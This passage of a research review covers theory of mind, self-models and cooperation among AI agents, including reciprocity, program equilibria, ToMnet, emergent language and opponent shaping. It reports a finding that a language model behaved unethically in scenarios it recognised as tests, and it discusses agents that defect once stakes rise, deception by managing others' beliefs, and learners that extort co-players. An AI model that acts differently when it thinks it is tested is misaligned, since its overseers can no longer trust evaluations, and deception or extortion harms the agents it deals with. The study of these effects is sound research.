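value of an action = own payoff + sum over the others of (belief that the other is a Reciprocator × the other's payoff)

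Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to give its partner 3. A Reciprocator gives if its belief in the partner is above one third. That belief starts at one half, so the Reciprocator is generous to strangers, but it stops giving once a partner's behaviour looks selfish.

An agent needs second-order reasoning to interpret a refusal. If Bob has refused to help Alice and Alice then refuses to help Bob, she may be selfish, or she may be a Reciprocator who has concluded that Bob is selfish. An agent that ignored what Alice believes about Bob would confuse retaliation with selfishness. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues have each agent assume that everyone who saw the same events drew the same conclusions from them, so one shared set of beliefs replaces an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs.

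Reciprocators competed with selfish agents and unconditional altruists in games whose options and payoffs changed every time, so no fixed rule such as tit-for-tat could apply. Reciprocators became the most common type once each pair met at least three times. With nine meetings, they stayed ahead of the selfish agents until about 30% of actions were errors. They also won when agents never met twice, provided enough of their actions were public. Mistaken observations did more damage than mistaken actions. When agents misperceived 7.5% or more of what they saw, selfish agents took over, because the Reciprocators' beliefs came to differ while each assumed they were still shared.

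In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator faced the best-known fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, a more generous version of it, extortion strategies, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that worked and changes one that didn't. The cooperative rules broke down once errors exceeded 10%, while the Reciprocator coped with two to three times that rate. Players that always defected still won when games were very short or noisy, or when the benefit of cooperation was little more than the sacrifice it required.

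The Reciprocator had a large advantage because its prior gave some weight to every type of agent in the tournament. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that no agent can fake being a Reciprocator without behaving like one. That is true while the behaviour lasts, but the Reciprocator's prior did not include an agent that cooperates until the stakes are high enough and then defects.

### Where a self-model comes from

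The Reciprocator must know what it values before it can judge whether Alice values the same things. This is the self-first account of how minds understand each other, in which an agent knows itself and projects this knowledge onto others. Engineers often build agents this way. In Gurney's model, for example, an agent bases its initial estimate of its opponent's sophistication on its own.

Dix (2017), in *I in an other's eye*, argues that humans developed in the opposite order, and that self-knowledge is a by-product of social life. He proposes four stages:

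1. An animal reacts to the creatures around it.
2. A hunter predicts how its prey will react, without imagining what it would do as prey.
3. People predict other people, whose minds contain models of them. To predict you well, I need your model of me.
4. Having a model of myself as others see me, I start to use it directly and leave the others out.

Each stage is useful in itself, whereas a self-first account has to explain what use self-knowledge was before there was anyone to apply it to. Dix also points out that experts find it hard to describe how they think, which would be surprising if knowing one's own mind were easy. He cites evidence that children start to understand and talk about their own mental states at about the same time as other people's. This counts against the self-first account, but it doesn't favour Dix's account either, since a single ability that children apply to everyone,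 themselves included, would produce the same pattern. Dix accepts that his argument can't prove how people evolved and offers it partly as a guide for building machines.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an online essay, applies similar reasoning to language models. In many games, predicting a co-player requires predicting what it expects of you. Developers train language models to satisfy users, who also have expectations of the model. The essay concludes that this training pushes models to represent themselves and anticipate their own actions. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to come true because the agent holds it, such as "I will grab that glass of water".

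The essay's main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that the model often behaved unethically in test scenarios it had recognised as artificial, and was more likely to do so if it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation than if it suspected a trap. This suggests that Gemini considers what the experimenter expects of it, which is different from being able to predict its own behaviour.

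To anticipate a user, a model needs to know what people expect of AI assistants, which takes only a general idea of AI assistants. It needs to know its own peculiarities only if the co-player knows them too. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that asking models about themselves gave no better forecasts than asking about AI agents in general. Berends's second-order agents also needed no new self-knowledge, because they reused beliefs they already had to work out what a partner thought of them. To test the essay's argument directly, researchers could train one copy of a model against opponents that adapt to it and another against opponents that don't, then compare how much better each copy predicts itself than it predicts other models.

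### Programs that read each other

Agents that are similar enough may be able to cooperate without any history together. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate in a single round and get 3 each. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1, because the other program defects. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

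This program is fragile because it defects against a program that follows the same rule but is written slightly differently. Program equilibria can also be unfair. Two programs can enforce a deal in which one player gets barely more than the payoff of 1 it could secure alone.

AI agents will rarely see each other's full code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues instead give the agents a single number that measures how similar they are. An agent can then follow the rule "cooperate if we are similar enough". An agent that adopts a greedier rule becomes less similar to the other agent, and so loses the other's cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code.

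*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines an equilibrium for players whose similarity ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, it is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When similarity is close enough to 1, the only equilibrium is the best outcome the players can reach by all doing the same thing. In one of the paper's games, full cooperation is the only equilibrium once similarity exceeds one half, and in another, once it exceeds two thirds. But complete similarity is hard to achieve for language-model agents, which would need the same base model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same prompt.

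### Choosing against a copy

A harder case is the one that Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents faced: a single round in which two similar agents choose at the same moment. Suppose an agent thinks that whatever it does, its copy will do the same with probability *p*. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, it can expect:

- Cooperate: 3*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- Defect: 1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

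Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when 7*p* is more than 5, so *p* must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. Strangers sometimes match the agent's choice by chance, so the agent can be less than 71% sure that it faces an exact copy and still do better by cooperating. If strangers cooperate half the time, a 3/7 chance of an exact copy brings *p* up to 5/7.

Causal decision theorists, who count only what a choice causes, reject this calculation for the same reason classical game theorists do. Let *c* be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating then gives the agent 3*c*, and defecting gives it 5*c* + (1 − *c*), or 1 + 4*c*. Defecting is better by 1 + *c*, whatever *c* is. The agent's choice may be evidence about *c*, but it doesn't change *c*. The philosopher David Lewis objected to choosing an action for the good news it would bring, which he dismissed as "managing the news".

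Defenders of the calculation point out that two copies reasoning this way get 3 each, while two copies following causal decision theory get 1 each. Causal theorists answer that each copy in the second pair faced a defector and did as well as anyone could against it.

A stronger reply is that two exact copies in the same situation run the same decision procedure, which has only one output, so one copy's move can't change while the other's stays fixed. This seems right to many people for perfect copies. It is less convincing for two agents that agree 80% of the time because they learned from similar data, since it is hard to say that they run the same procedure.

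The two sides agree when the choice is made before the copying. Someone who can bind all their future copies to a policy causes every copy to cooperate by choosing cooperation. A developer who trains a model and then deploys thousands of instances is in this position. The two sides also agree about Tennenholtz's programs, because a player who changes its program causes the other program to respond differently.

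### Prediction without concern

Modelling someone accurately doesn't give an agent a reason to treat them well. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) varied prediction and concern separately in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Active inference is a theory in which agents act to minimise expected free energy, which in this study means maximising expected payoffs plus the value of learning about the co-player. Each agent weights its co-player's payoff by λ and its own by 1 − λ.

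The level of concern that cooperation requires follows from the payoffs. If the co-player cooperates with probability *c*, cooperating costs the agent 1 + *c*, as in the causal theorist's calculation, and gains the co-player 4 − *c*. An agent that considers only the current round and ignores the value of information should cooperate if

λ × (4 − *c*) > (1 − λ) × (1 + *c*), which simplifies to λ > (1 + *c*)/5

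The threshold is 0.2 against an agent certain to defect and 0.4 against one certain to cooperate. It is higher against a cooperator because defecting gains more. The simulated agents chose with some randomness, so cooperation increased gradually with λ. When both agents had the same λ, mutual cooperation passed 50% of rounds near λ = 0.40 and 80% by λ = 0.50. In a formula for agents that don't learn about each other, the rise is steepest at λ = 0.451.

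Agents that learned to predict each other but had no concern for each other (λ = 0) never cooperated. With the same ability to predict and a λ of 0.6, pairs cooperated in 95% of rounds. But a concerned agent that met an unconcerned one earned about five points less per round. In another test, a concerned agent predicted a permanent defector's moves almost perfectly but still cooperated with it for 100 rounds, earning nothing. Because its concern was fixed, it could not act on these predictions. The Bayesian Reciprocator avoids this problem by lowering its concern as its belief in the partner falls.

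The comparison is weaker evidence about prediction than it seems, because the agents looked only one round ahead, and those without concern were bound to defect however well they predicted. Looking further ahead greatly increased cooperation when the co-player reciprocated. Agents with a λ of 0.3 cooperated with a tit-for-tat player in 47% of rounds when they looked one round ahead and in 95% when they looked two rounds ahead. Between similar agents that barely reciprocated, looking further ahead slightly reduced cooperation.

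### Deception, extortion and pre-emptive attack

Deception depends on predicting how your behaviour will change someone else's beliefs. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* gives the example of a chess player who leaves a piece undefended and sees that the opponent hasn't noticed. The player quickly makes a move elsewhere, because a long pause would suggest there was something to think about. Berends's second-order agents used the same skill honestly. They sometimes gave something away to show a partner what they were willing to trade, expecting a better offer in return. An agent that can do this can also send a false signal, though Berends's game left little room for that because each side could see what the other had.

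Extortion exploits a co-player's ability to adapt. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that force a fixed relationship between the two players' scores. One of them ensures that the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times its victim's. A victim that only adjusts its play to raise its own score ends up cooperating every time, and averages 1.91 points per round to the extortioner's 3.73. Press and Dyson observed that only a player with a theory of mind can do better, because it can recognise the extortion and refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. Modelling the other player therefore helps the victim as well as the extortioner, though both score less while the victim refuses.

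A pre-emptive attack can happen even if neither side wants to fight. Dix imagines a man with a spear approaching a woman who has an axe beside her. Suppose each gets a payoff of 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both do best if neither attacks, but attacking is the better choice for anyone who thinks the other is more likely than not to attack.

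The man thinks there is a 20% chance that the woman is hostile. If he considers only her motives, he holds back. Then he realizes that she can't tell whether he is hostile. He estimates that even if she is peaceful, there is a 40% chance that she will attack out of fear. This raises his estimate of the total probability of an attack to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%, so he attacks first. The economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Thinking about the other person's beliefs causes a fight that someone who considered only motives would have avoided.

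Dix uses the scene to make the opposite point. When the woman picks up her axe, the man's obvious reaction is to raise his spear. But he realises that she picked it up only because she thinks he is aggressive, so he lowers his spear and the danger passes. He reasons about her beliefs in both versions, but in Dix's he has time to change her mind before either of them acts, and he can do so in a way she can see.

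Gurney's model addresses when an agent in a conflict should reason about the other's mind. The case for doing so grows with how much the two sides' information differs, how hard it is to calculate the best move directly, and how unequal in sophistication the agent believes they are. If the total of these factors passes a threshold, the agent models its opponent and then decides whether to trust the result, which it should do less readily in a complex conflict. Gurney warns that such reasoning wastes computation when it isn't needed and can lead to false conclusions if it stops at the wrong depth. The model is theoretical so far, with no simulation or data behind it. It also defines success as understanding the opponent accurately, so an agent that correctly judges its opponent's fear succeeds equally whether it then attacks or backs down.

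## Experiments that train agents from scratch to predict and communicate

Berends's traders and the Bayesian Reciprocator could reason about other minds because their designers built that ability in. To find out whether learning can produce it, researchers train a network with random initial weights in a small artificial world. The agent has read no human text, so it can't have copied a model of itself or others from people's writing. But the researchers still choose the world, the network's design and what to reward, and each of these choices can build in part of what they later find.

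### ToMnet

The food-truck model relied on a hand-written account of how people plan. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead trained a neural network called ToMnet to work out for itself how agents behave. ToMnet watches agents move around a grid of 11 by 11 squares with walls and four coloured objects. It keeps meeting agents it has never seen before and has to predict what each will do. The network has three parts:

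1. The character net reads records of the agent's past episodes and turns them into a short list of numbers describing what kind of agent it is.
2. The mental state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode and turns this into another list, describing what the agent has in mind at the moment.
3. The prediction net combines both lists with the present layout of the grid. It predicts the agent's next move, the object it will take and the squares it will visit.

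Training adjusts all three parts together to make the predictions more accurate, without specifying what the lists should contain. ToMnet's general knowledge of agents works like a prior in Bayes' rule, which it updates by observing a particular agent. For very simple agents, which moved at random but had individual habits, its predictions came close to those of exact Bayesian inference. It could also learn a lot from a single episode. When an agent had gone out of its way to reach a distant object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would do so again, but its predictions were less certain when the agent had taken the nearest object.

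Some of the agents were themselves trained neural networks. One type was blind, another could see but had no memory, and a third had both sight and memory. ToMnet learned from 120 of these agents and then predicted the behaviour of 120 new ones. The agents without memory explored by following walls, and ToMnet also separated those that went clockwise from those that went anticlockwise, a difference the researchers hadn't noticed.

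The false-belief test used agents that could see only the 5 by 5 squares around them but could remember what they had seen. Each agent had to step on a star before taking its favourite object. When it reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would swap places. If they swapped out of its sight, the agent set off for where its favourite had been.

ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, including the object's true location. It still predicted that the agent would return to the object's old location if the swap happened out of the agent's view, and would change course if the swap was in view. However, its predictions also gave some weight to swaps that were too far away for the agent to notice. The pattern was much the same when the training data contained no swaps, and therefore no examples of an agent acting on a false belief of this kind. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute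 this to training on the behavior of competent agents with limited sight, not to anything special in the network's design.

A simpler explanation is that ToMnet learned that agents react to what is near them and otherwise keep heading where they were heading. In this grid, those two rules lead to nearly the same predictions as an understanding of false belief. The predictions would differ if, for example, another agent could tell the first one about a distant swap.

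ToMnet could also learn to state where an agent believed each object was, but only after training on the agents' own reports of their beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this method would scale, because an observer in the real world rarely gets such reports. ToMnet also never acts on its predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would learn to model others because this helped it achieve its own goals.

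### Using one's own policy to read a partner

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) trained agents in games where an agent's reward depended on its co-player's goal, which the agent couldn't see. Their method, Self Other-Modeling, has the agent infer this goal by working out what its own goal would be if it had acted as the co-player did.

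The agent's policy is a neural network with three inputs: the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its current guess at the co-player's goal. After each move by the co-player, the agent does the following:

1. It runs its own policy from the co-player's position, putting the guess where its own goal would normally go.
2. It checks how likely the policy would have been to make the move that the co-player made.
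3. It adjusts the guess, usually ten times, to make that move more likely, and leaves the policy itself unchanged.
4. It uses the new guess to choose its own next move.

Suppose the co-player walks past two red coins to reach a blue one. The agent would do this only if it were collecting blue, so it shifts its guess about the co-player's goal toward blue. The food-truck model also infers goals from actions, but here the agent uses its own policy as the model of how others plan.

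In the coin game, two partners share a grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each partner has a secret colour, and both receive the same reward:

(coins of one partner's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

If the two agents collect all eight useful coins between them, they get 16 + 16 = 32. If they collect four of one partner's colour, two of the other's and two of the useless colour, they get only 16 + 4 − 4 = 16. An agent therefore has to tell its partner's coins from the useless ones.

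Agents using Self Other-Modeling learned to do this, though not as well as agents that were told their partner's colour. Two other kinds of agent learned to predict their partner's next move and were right about half the time, but they still picked up as many useless coins as coins of their partner's colour. Their predictions contained some information about the partner, but the agents hadn't learned to use it to make better choices.

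The method also worked against rivals. In a game where two agents needed the same scarce ingredients and only one could finish its recipe, agents using the method won about 75–80% of the time against simpler agents. They lost by a wide margin to agents that were told the rival's goal. The method's advantage was smaller in a game where one partner had to hold down a switch while the other walked through a door. In that game, an agent could use its own policy to infer its partner's goal only after learning to play both roles.

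Across the three games, agents settled on the right goal before the episode ended in about 60–80% of episodes. When they succeeded in the coin and recipe games, they usually did so within five steps. But the method builds the self-first account into the algorithm, and it depends on the other agent being similar. Raileanu and colleagues supplied the list of possible goals, tested agents that had learned the same games, and left co-players that think differently for later work.

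### Keeping track of who knows what

An agent may need to know what others know as well as what their goals are. In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) built a game called SymmToM in which agents have to track each other's knowledge. Three or four agents move around a grid and collect pieces of information. On each turn, an agent can move one square and say one piece that it knows. Every agent can see where the others are, but can hear only those in neighbouring squares.

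An agent earns a point for each new piece it hears and for each listener who learns something new from it. Once it has every piece, it can step on its own recharge base for a large bonus (12 points with four agents and four pieces). It then forgets everything except what it knew at the start. To do well, an agent has to know who is missing which pieces, including who has just forgotten some. If it sees two others standing together out of earshot, it has to guess what they told each other.

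Sclar and colleagues gave some agents a table of who knows what and mostly hand-written rules for updating it. One rule, for example, was that everyone near a speaker heard what the speaker said. One version of the agents assumed that nothing was said in conversations they couldn't hear, and another assumed that each speaker in those conversations chose the piece of information that the fewest listeners knew. A third learned to estimate what was said, but it generally did no better than the hand-written rules, and sometimes much worse.

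The best version in each setting earned 42% more on average than agents with an ordinary trainable memory. The table below shows two of the twelve settings, both with four agents on the small grid.

| Agent | Reward with 4 pieces | Reward with 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 34 | 13 |
| Ordinary trainable memory | 30 | 16 |
| Best version with a table of who knows what | 40 | 26 |
| Told what everyone knows | 70 | 32 |
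| Fixed routine | 60 | 74 |

In eleven of the twelve settings, agents that were told what everyone knew did better than the best version with a table. But whenever there were more pieces of information than agents, they did worse than a fixed routine in which every agent goes to the centre, recites what it knows one piece at a time, recharges and returns. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in deciding where to go and what to say, which a better model of the others wouldn't have solved.

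Sclar and colleagues also placed the trained agents in situations designed to test theory of mind. Agents that were told what everyone knew passed a test meant for second-order theory of mind 76% of the time. Agents with no memory passed it 74% of the time, even though they couldn't keep track of what anyone had heard, so the test can't be measuring what one agent thinks another believes. The researchers suggest that the other agent's movements gave the tested agent useful cues.

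### A model of one's own attention

Attention in a neural network determines how much each part of the input affects what the network does next. The transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on it. According to neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema. This model helps the brain predict and control its attention, and the same mechanism helps it follow what other people are attending to. If this is right, an artificial agent that learns to predict its own attention should also become better at dealing with others.

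In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), Liu, Bolotta and colleagues compared five agent designs. Four of them either had no separate model of attention or placed a second network before, after or beside the attention mechanism. In the fifth, the second network learned to predict the agent's attention and could switch parts of it off. The agents played two team games. In one, they tried to keep the moving ghosts out of everyone's view. In the other, two agents cleaned a maze of 13 by 13 squares.

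The design with a schema did best in both games, and in the ghost game this held across ten training runs. Liu and colleagues call the advantage "marginal" and the results preliminary. They measured reward, which doesn't show why the schema helped. An agent that controls its attention better may notice ghosts sooner without understanding its teammates any better.

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested more directly whether a schema helps one network read another's attention. They recorded the attention of sender networks sorting photographs into two groups, such as golf balls and garbage trucks, and made a scrambled copy of each record. A receiver network, which had also learned to sort photographs, trained on 1,314 of these records, each labelled as real or scrambled, and then judged 146 new ones. In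 networks with a schema, predicting their own attention made up 5% of the training objective and sorting photographs the rest.

Receivers with a schema judged the records more accurately, and senders with a schema were easier to judge. Schemas also improved performance in another experiment, where two agents had to predict each other to paint a scene together. The gains were specific to tasks that involved another agent's attention, which is evidence against the idea that a schema helps only by making the network more complex.

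The result for senders suggests that a self-model could also affect cooperation by making an agent easier for others to predict. Farrell and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks' internal activity became simpler when they learned to predict it. Being easier to predict would help an agent's partners but could also help its rivals.

However, the researchers recorded the attention of senders with a schema after the schema had modified it. The modification may have left patterns that made scrambling easier to spot, whether or not the senders had become more predictable. Recognising a scrambled record is also a much simpler task than working out what another agent is attending to and why.

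### A language that starts with no words

In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) study how structures that matter to theories of consciousness might arise, and leave open whether any machine has experiences. They wanted to know whether agents would start to communicate about themselves without a built-in representation of a self, so they gave the agents no word for "I", no part of the network reserved for a self-model and no separate training objective for predicting their own state.

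Two agents, A and B, have separate networks with memory. At the start of each ten-step episode, each receives a private state of 0, 1 or 2, and a context number from 0 to 5. At every step, each agent sends one of six tokens or stays silent. It also chooses one action for itself and one for its partner:

- Right action for itself = (own state + own context + step number) mod 3
- Right action for its partner = (partner's state + own context + step number) mod 3

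"Mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by three. Suppose A's context is 4, the step number is 3 and B's state is 2. These add up to 9, so A's correct action for B is 0. If B's state were 1, the correct action would be 2. Without knowing B's state, A can only guess, and will be right a third of the time. The tokens have no meaning at first, so the agents have to develop a code.

### What the messages meant

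In all ten of Wu and Xiao's training runs, the agents learned to send their own state. In contexts they hadn't met in training, their messages carried about 36 times as much information about the sender's state as about the partner's. Cutting off the messages lowered the reward by 0.288. The codes differed between runs and between the two agents in each pair, A and B, so A used one code to speak and learned another to understand B. When Wu and Xiao paired A agents with A agents, or B agents with B agents, the messages added only 0.037 and 0.044 to the reward.

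The researchers read these tokens as self-reference because each one is mainly about the sender, follows the same rule in every context, and is necessary for the partner to do well. Wu and Xiao call such tokens indexical, after words like "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them.

But the task makes this result almost inevitable, because a sender's own state is the only information it has that its partner needs. The sender doesn't know its partner's state at first, and the partner doesn't need to be told it. Wu and Xiao themselves say the structure of the task predicts this.

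The agents also have no separate token for "I". A token might mean something like "state 2", and the receiver knows whose state it is because there is only one possible sender. The comparison with "I" is also weak because A and B don't share a code, whereas English speakers share one rule for using "I". Wu and Xiao expect a separate token for the speaker to become useful if three or more agents share a channel and can't tell who is speaking, but they haven't tested this.

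Each agent's memory held information about its own state and its partner's. For this test, Wu and Xiao showed each agent its own state only at the start of the episode, but a probe could still recover that state perfectly from the agent's memory at every later step. The probe did no better than chance on the partner's state at the start, but it was 99.9% accurate after two exchanges of messages. The agents use this information to choose their actions, so it counts as a minimal model of self and other, though each model is little more than a remembered number. Wu and Xiao expected this result too, because the agents had memory and a reason to use it.

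### Hearing their own mistakes

The result that Wu and Xiao consider most important came from adding an echo. After each message, the sender received a copy of what it had sent, but a quarter of the time the researchers replaced the copy with a random token. They also introduced a small penalty for speaking, so the agents learned to stay silent much of the time. They then measured how much more often an agent spoke after a wrong echo than after a correct one, and ran several controls:

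| Condition | Increase in speaking after a wrong echo |
|---|---|
| Sender, with all inputs | 11.8 percentage points |
| Sender, with the partner's messages silenced | 11.7 points |
| Sender, with the echo silenced | under 0.1 points |
| The sender's partner | 0.1 points |
| Sender trained without an echo | −0.2 points |

The increase appeared in all ten runs, though it was only 1.4 points in one. The controls show that the sender was reacting to its own echo, not to anything its partner did. The agents trained without an echo communicated almost as well as the others, so the reaction isn't simply a side effect of learning to communicate.

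Another control tested what the sender was comparing with the echo. In some episodes, the researchers changed the message itself, so that the partner received the wrong token and the echo repeated it. In others, they changed only the echo, and the partner received the right token. The sender reacted equally often in both cases, so it was comparing the echo with the message it had chosen to send and had no independent knowledge of what its partner had received.

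The agent could also have been reacting to tokens that looked unusual. To test this, Wu and Xiao trained a probe to detect wrong echoes and then chose the replacement tokens from those the agent might itself have sent. The probe's accuracy fell only from 91% to 87%, well above a baseline of 66%. This shows that the network held information about the mismatch itself, but not that this information caused the agent to speak.

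### Simpler explanations for the echo result

A thermostat also compares a reading with a target and reacts when they differ. Wu and Xiao answer that people set a thermostat's target, whereas these agents compare the echo with a message they chose themselves, in a code they developed. This difference makes the mechanism a self-model in a narrow sense, because the agent uses information about its own output to choose its next action, though that information covers only one token from the previous step.

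Calling the reaction "repair" is harder to justify. Only three of the ten runs developed what Wu and Xiao call active repair, in which agents spoke more than 20% of the time after a wrong echo. In five other runs, agents spoke a little under 10% of the time after a wrong echo, too rarely to produce a measurable benefit. In the remaining two, they hardly reacted.

When the researchers changed the message itself, most senders that spoke again did not correct the mistake. They repeated the wrong token 39% of the time and sent the token they had originally intended only 5% of the time, less often than the 14% expected from a random choice among the seven symbols.

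The echo also seems less essential for detecting errors than the table suggests. In agents trained without an echo, a probe could detect the altered messages with 91% accuracy at step 6 and 96% at step 9. Wu and Xiao think these agents inferred indirectly, over several steps, that messages had been altered. If so, the echo mainly made the information available sooner and gave the agents something to react to.

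The researchers provided the echo, decided how often it would be wrong and introduced the penalty for speaking in stages. The agents developed only a way of using the echo. This is still emergent in the sense used here, because nobody rewarded them for detecting a wrong echo. Since the reaction brought no measurable benefit in most runs, it is unclear why training produced it so consistently.

### What was built in and what emerged

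The table orders the studies by how much of the model of self or other the researchers supplied, starting with the most.

| Study | Built in | Developed in training |
|---|---|---|
| SymmToM | A table of who knows what, and most of the rules for updating it | Using the table to decide where to go and what to say |
| Self Other-Modeling | Inferring a co-player's goal through the agent's own policy, from a fixed list of goals | The policy, and using the inferred goal to choose moves |
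| Attention schema | A network that predicts the agent's own attention, and training for that purpose | Better judgements about another network's attention |
| ToMnet | Training to predict others, with a view of the whole grid | Predictions that allow for false beliefs |
| Wu and Xiao | A message channel, an echo and a penalty for speaking | A code, memory of both agents' states and a reaction to wrong echoes |

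SymmToM and Self Other-Modeling provide good evidence that information about other agents' knowledge and goals is useful, but little evidence about whether agents would acquire it without help. ToMnet's handling of false beliefs is the most striking ability to emerge in any of the five experiments, but ToMnet was trained directly to predict and never had to act.

No agent in these studies learned by itself to represent what its co-player wants when it was rewarded only for its score. Wu and Xiao's agents come closest, since they were rewarded for choosing the right actions and learned to remember their partner's state. But the partner had told them that state, and it was a number rather than a belief or desire.

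The worlds in these experiments were small, and in most of them an agent had little to gain from understanding a partner deeply. Wu and Xiao expect richer environments to produce richer self-models, but have so far tested only one simple task. Agents would have a stronger reason to model a partner if their own actions changed what that partner learned.

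## Experiments in which agents learn to influence one another

When two agents learn from the same repeated game, each one's learning changes the game for the other. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that ordinary learners cope badly with this. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Whatever the co-player does, cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the co-player's by 2.

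Each agent's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A simple learner treats the co-player's current policy as fixed and repeatedly adjusts its own probabilities in the direction that most increases its payoff.

Suppose that agent A responds only to agent B's last move, and that its probability of cooperating is *d* higher after B cooperates than after B defects. If B cooperates, it loses 1 point now and gains an average of 2*d* in the next round, discounted by a factor of 0.96. B therefore benefits from cooperating only if *d* is above about 0.52. Agents start with random policies, so *d* is usually far lower and B learns to defect. A learns to defect for the same reason. A higher *d* would give B a reason to cooperate, but A's learning ignores this effect as long as it treats B's policy as fixed.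 In 50 training runs, pairs of simple learners averaged −1.98, almost the same as if they had always defected.

### Learning with the co-player's learning in view

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, was the first to have an agent take account of how its own policy affects what its co-player learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a potential partner. A simple learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where V₁ is agent 1's expected total payoff and θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two agents' policies. A LOLA agent tries to increase

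V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇V₂)

Here ∇V₂ is the direction in which agent 2 can change its own policy to raise its own payoff fastest, and η is the size of the step it takes. The second term in the brackets is therefore agent 2's policy after its next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, because what agent 2 gains from cooperating depends on how agent 1 responds. For small steps, agent 1 changes its policy in the direction

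∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

- ∇₁V₁ is the simple learner's update, which raises agent 1's payoff against agent 2's present policy.
- ∇₂V₁ is how agent 1's payoff would change if agent 2's policy changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 gains if agent 2 cooperates more.
- ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.

Multiplying the last two together favours changes that lead agent 2 to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1. Agent 2 will learn to cooperate only if cooperating increases its own reward, so agent 1 has a reason to raise *d* by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. If both agents do this, they end up close to tit-for-tat. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for simple learners, and their average reward was −1.06.

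### Where LOLA fails

LOLA needs the co-player's parameters and payoffs, which a rival is unlikely to reveal. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the co-player's policy from its moves, in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin but loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with full access picked coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while those that estimated the policy did so about 60% of the time. Simple learners picked coins regardless of colour.

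LOLA is also inconsistent when both agents use it, because each assumes that the other is a simple learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), LOLA fails when agents press ahead expecting the opponent to respond. Adding a level of reasoning about the opponent doesn't solve this. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with one that correctly assumed it was facing LOLA, both scored lower than two ordinary LOLA agents did against each other.

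A LOLA agent can also extort its co-player. Against a simple learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the simple learner −1.54, which was still better than the −1.99 it got against another simple learner. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that the outcome between two LOLA agents depends on how many of the co-player's learning steps they look ahead. When they look a few steps ahead, the co-player they imagine is still close to the real one, and they cooperate. When they look many steps ahead, the imagined co-player becomes a simple learner that is easy to exploit and has little in common with the real one, and both agents score poorly. One of these policies, held fixed, still extorted a new simple learner into cooperating on unfair terms, so the agents had not simply learned to defect.

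### Shaping without seeing inside the co-player

Meulemans and colleagues' own method doesn't need access to the co-player's parameters. The agent plays a long series of games against a co-player that updates its policy after each one. It remembers the whole series and changes its weights only at the end, to increase its total reward. If its behaviour in early games teaches the co-player to cooperate, it earns more reward in later games, so reinforcement learning can strengthen that behaviour.

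It is hard to give each move the right amount of credit. A simple learner usually updates from a batch of games played in parallel. In a batch of 100, one move has only about a hundredth of the influence on the next update, but the updated policy applies to all 100 games. A training method that credits a move only with what follows in the same game misses most of its effect. When the researchers trained the same network with an earlier method that gave too much weight to the current game, the whole group ended up defecting.

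With the correct weighting, agents that trained against simple learners learned to extort them. The agents defected little early in a series and exploited the simple learners' cooperation toward the end. When two of these extorting agents then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

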